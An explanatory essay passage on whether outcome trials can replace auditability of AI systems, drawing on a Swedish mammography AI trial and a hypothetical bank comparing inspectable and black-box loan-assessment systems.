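Radiologists working with AI detected more cancers without raising more false alarms, and the difference in detection was statistically significant. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it narrowly passed.

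A hospital could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence even if no one can follow the software's calculation. The evidence is much stronger than a high AUC because it covers what happened to women when radiologists used the system in ordinary screening. But because the trial tested the software and the radiologists together, it doesn't show that the software would be safe without them.

Published trials may make AI look better than it is. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported positive results on their main measure. Some of that success is probably real, since researchers tend to run trials on their most promising systems, but failed trials may also be less likely to be published.

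### When a trial is not enough

A trial can replace auditability when results arrive quickly, people can count them reliably, and serious harms are common enough to show up in the trial. Sorting the bank's mail meets these conditions, and card fraud detection mostly does. If a black box wins a fair trial on such a task, the bank has little reason to insist on steps it can inspect, except that they make problems easier to fix.

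Rare harms are harder to detect in a trial. Even with 106,000 women, the Swedish trial was too small to establish whether a 12% drop in cancers between screenings was real, because fewer than two women in every 1,000 had one. Suppose Team B's system makes a disastrous recommendation on one file in 5,000, perhaps approving a large loan to a company that doesn't exist. A trial of 1,000 files would miss the problem 82% of the time, yet the bank would face about two such loans a year. A validator who can inspect Team A's steps might notice that none of them checks whether the company exists, and add that check. Inspection could also miss the problem, but it can find it before the first bad loan.

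Slow feedback also means that the system may change before the results arrive. The Swedish researchers began enrolling women in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A hospital that buys a later version has to judge whether the results still apply. Language models change faster. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that vendors release new models while organizations keep adjusting their prompts and documents. By the time the bank knew whether Team B's borrowers had repaid, it would probably be using a different model. It could keep the old one if the vendor allowed it, but would then miss several years of improvements.

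A bank that must give reasons for its decisions can't rely on a trial alone, however good the results. Even if a trial showed that Team B's system reduces defaults, the bank would have to test separately whether the reasons in the bakery's refusal letter are the real ones.

Team A's system also needs an outcome trial wherever one is practical. A reviewer can confirm that every figure matches the tax return and that the scorecard awarded every point correctly, but the system may still reject businesses that would have repaid.
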